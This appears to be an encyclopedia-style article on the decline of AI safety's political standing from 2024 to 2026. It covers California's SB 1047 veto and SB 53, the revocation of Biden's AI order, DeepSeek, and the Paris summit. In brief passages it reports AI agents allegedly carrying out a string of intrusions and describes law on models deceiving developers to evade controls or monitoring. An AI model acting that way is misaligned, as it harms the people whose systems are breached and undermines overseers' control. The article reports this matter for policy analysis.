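# The "vibe shift" against AI safety, late 2024 through 2025

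## AI safety's political standing before the shift, and the veto of California's SB 1047

Commentators use the term "vibe shift" against AI safety for the decline in AI safety's political standing between September 2024 and the end of 2025, mainly in the United States, in Britain and at international summits. "AI safety" here means the political cause of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a mass-casualty attack carried out with an AI system's help or a loss of human control over the system. AI policy is broader and also covers privacy, discrimination, copyright and jobs.

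AI safety entered mainstream politics in 2023, within months of the release of ChatGPT. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) remarked that no technology so dangerous had drawn so much money so quickly since the atomic bomb. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England acknowledging that AI could do catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies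 promised to publish safety plans. Little of this was required by statute in Britain or the United States. The summit pledges were voluntary, the institutes tested models by agreement with the companies, and a new president could revoke the executive order without Congress.

### Early talk of a vibe shift

Before any of these measures fell, some observers had already declared the AI safety cause beaten. On May 16, 2024, five days before the Seoul summit opened, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* described the resignation of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as the end of an era in the industry. ("Doomer" is a derisive word for someone who fears that AI will destroy humanity.) According to Axios, every competitor had adopted the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI should be released to the public quickly, and people who thought slowing the technology down was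 a crime now controlled much of the industry's money. The article said those who feared AI had lost in Silicon Valley but still had some influence in Washington, where Biden's order was starting to have an effect.

The phrase "vibe shift", borrowed from writing about fashion and culture, began to be applied to AI safety around the end of 2024. One early use is in Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, a newsletter for entrepreneurs and investors, published between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration in January 2025. It attributed the cooler mood towards AI safety largely to forecasts that had not come true: AI-assisted biological attack remained mostly hypothetical, AI agents were too brittle for sophisticated crime, and elections had passed without the predicted flood of deepfakes. It also pointed to politics, as technology companies had hurried to present themselves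 as champions of American values when Trump's return grew likelier. But Air Street Press thought that the argument over safety had become quieter while the institutions remained in place, and that safety advocates had got much of what they wanted, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were by then giving their strongest models to the British or American AI safety institute for pre-release testing.

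Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, blamed the advocates. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a year-end review with a section on "the vibe shift in Washington", she argued that they had frightened the public in 2023 and then overreached. Her examples include a proposal for a twenty-year pause in development, a plan for strict licensing with criminal liability, and an earlier call to ban open models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a threshold that Meta's Llama 2 already exceeded when it was released. A third explanation, common among supporters of regulation, is that investors and large companies outspent and outmaneuvered a young movement. The writer Scott Alexander gave a version of it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after the SB 1047 veto, drawing on anonymous sources who had worked for the bill.

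These explanations can all be partly true, but some have held up better than others. Two quiet years were evidence against forecasts of imminent disaster, but much weaker evidence against warnings about later systems. The point about brittle agents held up for less than two years. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what Johnson (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026) described as a string of intrusions by the company's agents. The overreach and industry-campaign explanations both rely heavily on SB 1047, so their strength depends largely on what the bill contained.

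### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Its final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Such laws use the number of operations, known as training compute, as a rough proxy for a model's abilities. The bill also applied to a company that further trained someone else's covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

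The bill defined "critical harms" as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of comparable severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

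The bill would have required a developer, before training began, to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol with a testing procedure specific enough for an outsider to check. The developer would then publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, a senior officer would sign an annual statement, and the developer would report safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required large cloud providers to identify customers who bought enough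 computing power to train a covered model, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the regulations and guidance that a state agency would issue.

Liability depended on whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". A court would weigh the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. This standard is close to ordinary negligence law. It is not strict liability in the legal sense, which applies however careful a developer has been, although Techdirt called the liability provisions strict. The Attorney General could sue for damages or a court order. Civil penalties on developers for safety violations applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent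 threat to public safety. The bill capped them at 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, so a developer that had spent $100 million on compute risked up to $10 million for the first and $30 million for a later one.

Wiener had already made concessions to reach this text. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that amendments in August 2024 removed a certification under penalty of perjury and dropped a planned Frontier Model Division. They also narrowed the ban on release from models with an unreasonable risk that they "can" cause critical harm to those with an unreasonable risk that they "will". One change made the bill stricter by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

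### Votes, allies and polls

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, with two Republicans voting for it and seven Democrats against, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9, according to the bill history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Many accounts instead give 49 to 15 for the Assembly and 29 to 9 for the Senate, counts that appear in two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

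The Center for AI Safety, the youth organization Encode Justice and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, backed it, as did Elon Musk, the *Los Angeles Times*, the California branch of the Service Employees International Union and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version but came to favor it after changes it had asked for. This split is hard to reconcile with the theory, popular among opponents, that big companies wanted the bill to crush small rivals.

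The opposition also crossed party lines. Representative Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, both Democrats, opposed the bill, as did many startups and investors, most loudly the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The industry's main argument, as Tong (2024) reported in *Contentious California AI bill passes legislature, awaits governor's signature*, was that the law could drive AI companies out of the state and hinder innovation. Critics worried most about open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Pelosi cited, argued that the shutdown requirement would wreck open-source AI. The bill's text contradicts this, because the requirement applied only to models that the developer still controlled. A better objection was that the safety protocol had to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards,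 and a company that publishes a model's parameters can't stop others from removing its safeguards. Supporters answered, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could still release an open model after testing it and reaching a reasonable judgment about its risks.

Supporters and opponents of the bill both produced polls, with nearly opposite results. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt 2024), a memo by a partner at the polling firm Bold Decision, reported that 28 percent of 1,005 likely voters favored the bill in August and 46 percent opposed it. Respondents had just read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. The question then described a new agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", possible fines in the tens of millions for small startups that did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats",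 and a risk that companies would leave the state. It gave no argument for the bill and left out the $100 million threshold that exempted nearly every startup.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported that 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill in mid-September and 25 percent opposed it. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats were in favor. Daniel Colson, whose institute campaigns for regulation, and Dean Ball, a policy researcher skeptical of regulation, wrote the question together. They described the bill's safety protocols, audits, certification, state board and lawsuits, then gave one argument from each side. The argument against the bill was that it could concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI, and the argument for it was that future models could help with cyberattacks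 or biological weapons.

The joint poll is the better guide, though it still described the bill to respondents in a single paragraph. Wording changed other answers just as much. Voters in Rosenblatt's survey preferred federal to state policy by 51 to 25 percent, but when the joint poll asked them to assume that Congress would do nothing, they wanted California to lead by 47 to 34 percent. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, reported even higher support from its own side's polls in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Support that ranges from 28 to 80 percent suggests that few voters had firm views on the bill, and AIPI itself conceded that AI mattered less to voters than other issues. A governor could therefore veto the bill with little political risk, even if a majority supported it.

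### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, a day before his deadline. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) accepted the bill's premise but disputed its method. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve and agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

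Newsom's first complaint was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. The bill's wording partly supports him. A state agency could have revised the compute threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million cost floor was fixed in the statute, so no regulator could have extended the law to a cheap but dangerous model. Supporters did not believe this was his real reason. Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody wanted the bill rejected for sparing small models, since opponents had demanded guarantees that small developers would be exempt and supporters had gladly given them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the explanation disingenuous in *Sad times for AI safety*. The gap in coverage was also a reason to add a second threshold, as Biden's order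 had done by setting a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Regulating by use suits a harm such as a biased hiring decision, because the employer who uses the system is best placed to prevent it. But it is poorly suited to the harms SB 1047 addressed. A terrorist who adapts a general-purpose model to design a weapon will not comply with rules for users, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out, and the original developer may be the last party in the chain that a law can reach.

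Newsom's most substantial reason for the veto was that rules should rest on evidence, specifically an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He pointed to the American AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks and to risk analyses by his own agencies. In 2024 there was little evidence that existing models could help cause mass casualties. The bill tried to draw on the institute's expertise too. It would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state's auditing rules to be consistent with it. Taken strictly, Newsom's position meant waiting for studies while the models improved, which was hard to reconcile with his own statement that waiting for a catastrophe was unacceptable.

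Newsom's critics looked to his alliances to explain the veto. Astral Codex Ten named the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election, reportedly lobbied against the bill. These ties show that opponents had access to the governor, but not that they changed his mind, and the post acknowledges how much of its account is guesswork. The theory that the AI safety movement overreached may help explain its reputation, but it doesn't fit SB 1047 closely, because the bill contained no pause, no licenses and no ban on open models. The legislature did not vote on an override. The bill had originally passed the Senate with the necessary two-thirds but had fallen six votes short of that in the Assembly.

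### The sequel: SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of expert advisers that included Li. Supporters of SB 1047 expected little from the group. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, before the group had reported. Its California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out that June, in time to influence the bill's later amendments. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature credits the group with "sound principles" and stresses transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

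Legislators narrowed SB 53 before it reached the governor. One version would have required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Amendments in July 2025 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to keep that ability, according to a further analysis by the committee (2025). Neither provision is in the final law. The last round of amendments confined the main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million and, in the committee's words, limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm".

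| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, whatever the cost; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage in some categories | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
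| Safety plan | Protocol that must meet a standard of reasonable care | Published framework that the developer writes and must follow |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published transparency report |
| Shutdown ability | Mandatory | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None; developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
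| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Use inside the company | Risk assessment before use beyond training and testing | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk, by default every three months, to the state |
| Cloud providers | Must identify large customers | No duties |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
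| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 53 differs from SB 1047 most in its standard of conduct. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own published plan and forbids it to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so a company with an undemanding plan has little to breach. Of Newsom's three objections to SB 1047, only the call for evidence had much effect on the law he signed. SB 53 keeps the compute threshold and doesn't consider where a system is deployed. The legislature conceded in the bill's findings that small models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but left the matter to future legislation.

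SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, after a first attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had failed, and the state's first annual summary of incident reports is due in 2027. California has since taken a harder line with the industry than the veto might have suggested. In late September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office was also monitoring AI companies' compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI in November. In the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the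 public. Johnson reported a further accusation that OpenAI had stonewalled state investigators. The lawsuit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal claim far older than any AI statute, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

A practical drawback of the narrower law, SB 53, is that it requires developers to report fewer intrusions of this kind than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic loss must be reported only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and that deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

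## The revocation of Biden's AI order and the argument from DeepSeek

SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as Executive Order 14110, Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. A week later, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, cited R1 as proof that the revocation was right.

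### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. Until Commerce set a technical definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

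Developers had to describe their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for such tests, developers had to hand over the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. The order set no standard that models had to meet, and developers did not need permission to release a model.

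Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry for national defense. The law allows the government to demand information for studies of industrial capacity. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce argued that military suppliers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether an enemy could sabotage them, and what an enemy could do with them. That is a reasonable case for collecting information, but it would have been a much weaker basis for blocking a release, which is one reason a stricter federal regime would probably have needed Congress.

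Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on January 26, 2024, and three days later the White House (2024) announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports of safety test results. In September, Commerce proposed requiring the reports quarterly. Companies would have had to disclose large training runs planned for the next six months and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The rule was still a proposal in November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and Commerce never finalized it.

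The order also assigned tasks to many federal agencies. NIST had to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming, and the Department of Energy had to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Other agencies worked on matters well outside AI safety. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to safeguards for the government's own use of AI in areas such as benefits, and to a final rule on discrimination in health programs.

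### The repeal

The Republican Party promised to repeal the order in its 2024 platform, which its convention adopted on July 15. The party called the order "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The complaint was as much about the order's provisions on discrimination as about its safety tests, which the platform did not mention.

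Trump kept the promise within hours of his inauguration. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the one on AI. The stated reasons concerned diversity programs, immigration, climate policy and inflation, not AI.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The word "safe" appears only once, in the title of Biden's order. Eric Gastfriend, who ran the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune (2025) that the new order was "a placeholder".

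The revocation immediately ended the president's instruction to collect reports, and with it the only federal requirement that frontier developers share their safety test results. It also left the proposed quarterly rule without a purpose. Gastfriend said agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies before Trump signed the second order.

Much survived the revocation, at least for a while. Commerce kept its existing survey answers, and NIST's published guidance remained available for voluntary use. Order 14179 told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, but only as the law allowed. A final regulation such as the health rule stays in force until an agency completes the process of changing it. The White House rewrote Biden's instructions on government use of AI in April 2025, but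 still required agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" systems. The US institute also stayed open, under a new name from June.

The legal powers behind the order also outlasted it. The Defense Production Act is a law passed by Congress, so a later president could use it to demand the same reports. The plan for cloud companies relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Trump confirmed that this emergency remained in effect in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

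### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

R1 was a reasoning model, meaning that it worked through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek had built it on DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. For a week R1 mainly interested people in the industry. Then, on Monday, January 27, investors decided that AI might need far fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. Nvidia, the main supplier of those chips, lost $589 billion in market value, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s $589 Billion DeepSeek Rout Is Largest in Market History*. Nusca (2025) reported that no American company had ever lost so much in a day.

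Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" the same day. But he also liked the idea of cheaper AI, as Meyer pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025). When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek threatened national security, Trump answered "No" and called it "a very good development" (quoted in Internet Governance Project, 2025).

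Much of the alarm came from a single number. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. The calculation is simple:

| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
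| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

A GPU hour is one hour of work by one chip, in this case Nvidia's H800, and DeepSeek ran 2,048 of them for just under two months. The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek said the total left out earlier research and the experiments used to choose the model's design and data. The total also excludes the further training that produced R1, though press reports, including Meyer's, often gave that total as the cost of R1.

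These omissions matter because a successful training run follows a lot of other work. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another open model, makes this point and reports elapsed time instead of a dollar figure. Its developers needed repeated experiments to find good settings for post-training and lost days to unstable hardware.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so it was wrong to say that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 somewhat weaker than the best American models of a year before, by perhaps a factor of two in training cost, so a model about eight times cheaper than those would have been normal progress. Amodei also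 cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. He had an interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, but DeepSeek's technical report supports his distinction between the cost of one training run and the cost of running a company.

### The race argument

On the day of the crash, Sacks wrote in a post that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He answered, "Obviously not." Fox Business quoted the post in *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. In a Fox News interview excerpted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2025), Sacks argued that the order had imposed over 100 pages of burdens on American companies and seemed to have been written for a world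 without global competition.

Meyer objected that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. This is a fair correction, although China's rules for public chatbots deal much more with political content than with the catastrophic risks covered by Biden's order.

A more serious problem is the lack of evidence that Biden's order had slowed anyone down. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to file the quarterly reports, which would take them a total of 5,000 working hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about two months of one employee's time each. The order was in force for almost 15 months, and when it ended American companies were still ahead, by seven to ten months according to Amodei.

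The order would not have hindered an American DeepSeek either. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training V3 took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3% of the order's reporting threshold of 10^26. That is also a problem for the order's defenders, because if a company could come close to the frontier with so little compute, the threshold would miss some of the models that the government most wanted to know about.

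Sacks's argument is stronger as a warning about where regulation was heading. Commerce expected more companies to cross the threshold as the technology advanced, and reporting requirements can lead to licensing. California's legislature had already passed the much stricter SB 1047. A country with a lead of only a few months has less room for serious mistakes than one with a lead of several years. But an argument against rules that might have followed doesn't show that the revoked ones did any harm.

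Many AI safety advocates saw January 2025 as a serious defeat. Some concluded that their plans for governing AI were obsolete because they assumed a friendlier administration and a comfortable American lead over China. They talked about winning over conservatives, speaking more directly to the public and taking jobs at AI companies. Others doubted that safety test results alone would ever persuade politicians. Some were calmer and pointed out that the mood around AI had already changed several times since ChatGPT and would change again.

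### The test of chip sales

Amodei accepted that the United States was in a race with China but drew a different lesson from it. He argued that companies would spend any savings from greater efficiency on training better models, so the number of chips a country had would matter as much as ever. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many chips, and he wanted the government to ban sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which were still legal. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, also called for tighter controls, though he wanted America to "race faster" as well.

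DeepSeek itself had described access to chips as its biggest bottleneck, according to Meyer. But Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the chip controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to take full effect.

The administration's own record on chips was uneven. It restricted H20 sales in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them again. In between, as PC Gamer reported, it scrapped Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have capped chip exports to most countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third parties. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

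Officials defended selling chips to China by arguing that Chinese companies that can buy American chips stay dependent on American technology, and that Huawei loses customers it needs to build a rival. That could be right over a decade. It is much harder to reconcile with the argument Sacks made in January 2025, when he treated the race as so close that America could not accept the burden of Biden's order. By the middle of the year he estimated that China was only three to six months behind. In a race that close, selling advanced chips to the other side is a bigger concession than a few thousand hours of paperwork. Officials used the race argument much less consistently against exports than against domestic regulation.

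### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan required by Order 14179, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. It consisted of recommendations to federal agencies, mostly about building data centers faster, reducing rules, and exporting American technology. Another recommendation was for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The plan could not repeal a regulation by itself, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the administration had dismantled many regulations in it.

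Yet several passages in "America's AI Action Plan" could have come from a safety organization. The plan acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models were poorly understood, which made them hard to trust in defense and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommended a research program on interpretability (the study of how a model produces its answers) and on ways to keep AI systems under control. It also called for building up the science of testing AI, and gave the renamed US institute the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It recommended stricter enforcement of chip export controls in the same month that the administration agreed to resume H20 sales.

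The plan is good evidence that the administration was more hostile to regulation and the language of "AI safety" than to the study of dangerous capabilities. But the plan did not restore what the revocation had removed. The institute could test a model only if the developer agreed, and no developer had to report anything to it.

### Federal oversight in 2026

Sacks kept using the race argument against new targets. In January 2026, Fortune reported, he told an interviewer that America could lose the race if states passed "1,200 different AI laws". In July he made the argument again in response to another Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building what users see on a website) at roughly 40 percent lower cost. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026),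 Sacks wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed bans on new data centers and a recent push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

Kimi K3 appeared after 18 months of the policy Sacks had recommended, with no federal reporting duty in force. If a strong Chinese model was evidence against regulation in January 2025, a stronger one in July 2026 should have been at least some evidence that deregulation had not secured the American lead. Sacks could reply that local opposition to data centers was a real obstacle that Washington had not removed. But federal pre-approval was still a proposal, so it could not have held American companies back.

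His opponents' position had changed. About five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic had proposed that Congress give the government standing authority to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. This went well beyond Biden's order, which only required companies to report alarming test results. Sacks attributed such proposals to "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture", meaning rules designed to protect established firms from competitors. The charge deserves some attention because a large company can afford a testing regime more easily than a small one. Axios noted that American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese company releases, and Moonshot planned to make Kimi K3 an open model.

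The administration took a middle course with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House added deadlines, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

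This can reasonably be called a reversal. Trump had revoked a reporting requirement as a barrier to innovation, but he was now setting dates by which companies should have their safety work audited. Biden's order had not asked for outside audits, and California's legislature had dropped them from SB 53. The administration was also asking companies to create teams devoted to safety, a word it had once left out of its AI policy.

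Critics of the accord can just as reasonably call it self-regulation. The companies hire their own auditors, and a voluntary commitment gives the government no power to stop a release. Biden's reporting duty was narrower, but it was compulsory. The timetable is also odd, because the auditors are due to be in place a month before the standards for internal controls. The accord therefore reversed the administration's position on whether the government should concern itself with frontier safety, but kept its 2025 decision not to impose binding federal duties on developers.

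## The Paris summit and the renaming of the British and American institutes

Three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Vice President JD Vance argued against AI regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris, held on February 10 and 11, 2025. It was the third summit in the series that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name, and the United States did the same in June.

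### From Bletchley to Paris

France changed the name, size and purpose of the summits. Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit and capped it at 100 people from 30 countries. The Paris AI Action Summit drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summit's themes were innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and wider access to AI, especially in poorer countries. President Emmanuel Macron also used it to raise money, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its AI sector.

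The Paris summit sidelined severe risks. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge AI risk researcher, described how participants hastily organized sessions on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city. The first International AI Safety Report, a product of the Bletchley process, was discussed in a back room. Many of the companies that had promised safety plans at Seoul had written them by then, but CSIS noted that none presented its plan at the summit, where they showed off new products instead.

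The summit's declaration called for AI that was "safe" as well as "secure and trustworthy", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Unlike the Bletchley declaration, it had no passage about catastrophic harm. Its few practical measures included a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. About 60 countries and organizations signed, including China and India, compared with 29 at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul. The United States and Britain, which had the most experienced government testers and most of the leading AI companies, did not sign.

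### Why the United States and Britain declined

The American government declined to give its reasons for not signing the declaration, Law Gazette reported. According to CSIS, it disliked the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in *The Times* that American officials had earlier insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that is right, the United States helped to keep severe risks out of a declaration it then refused to sign. The organizers can't have met all its demands, since the final text discusses the environment.

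Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. Its government agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The minister Twycross (2025) repeated this in a July letter to a member of the House of Lords and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

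Many observers suspected that Britain refused to sign the declaration to avoid annoying Washington. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, attributed the refusal to alignment with the United States and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the European Union's. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* interpreted the refusal more kindly, as a defence of Bletchley's legacy. The government's later support for its institute fits that interpretation, but refusing to sign did not add national security to the text, and Britain could have signed a declaration it mostly agreed with and published its objections. The wish to stay close to Washington probably influenced the decision at least partly.

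### Vance's speech

Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. In the transcript, Vance's *Remarks* (2025), he makes four main points:

- The administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" and make the United States the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and American AI must not become a tool of censorship.
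- AI policy should favor workers, whom AI would make more productive and never replace.

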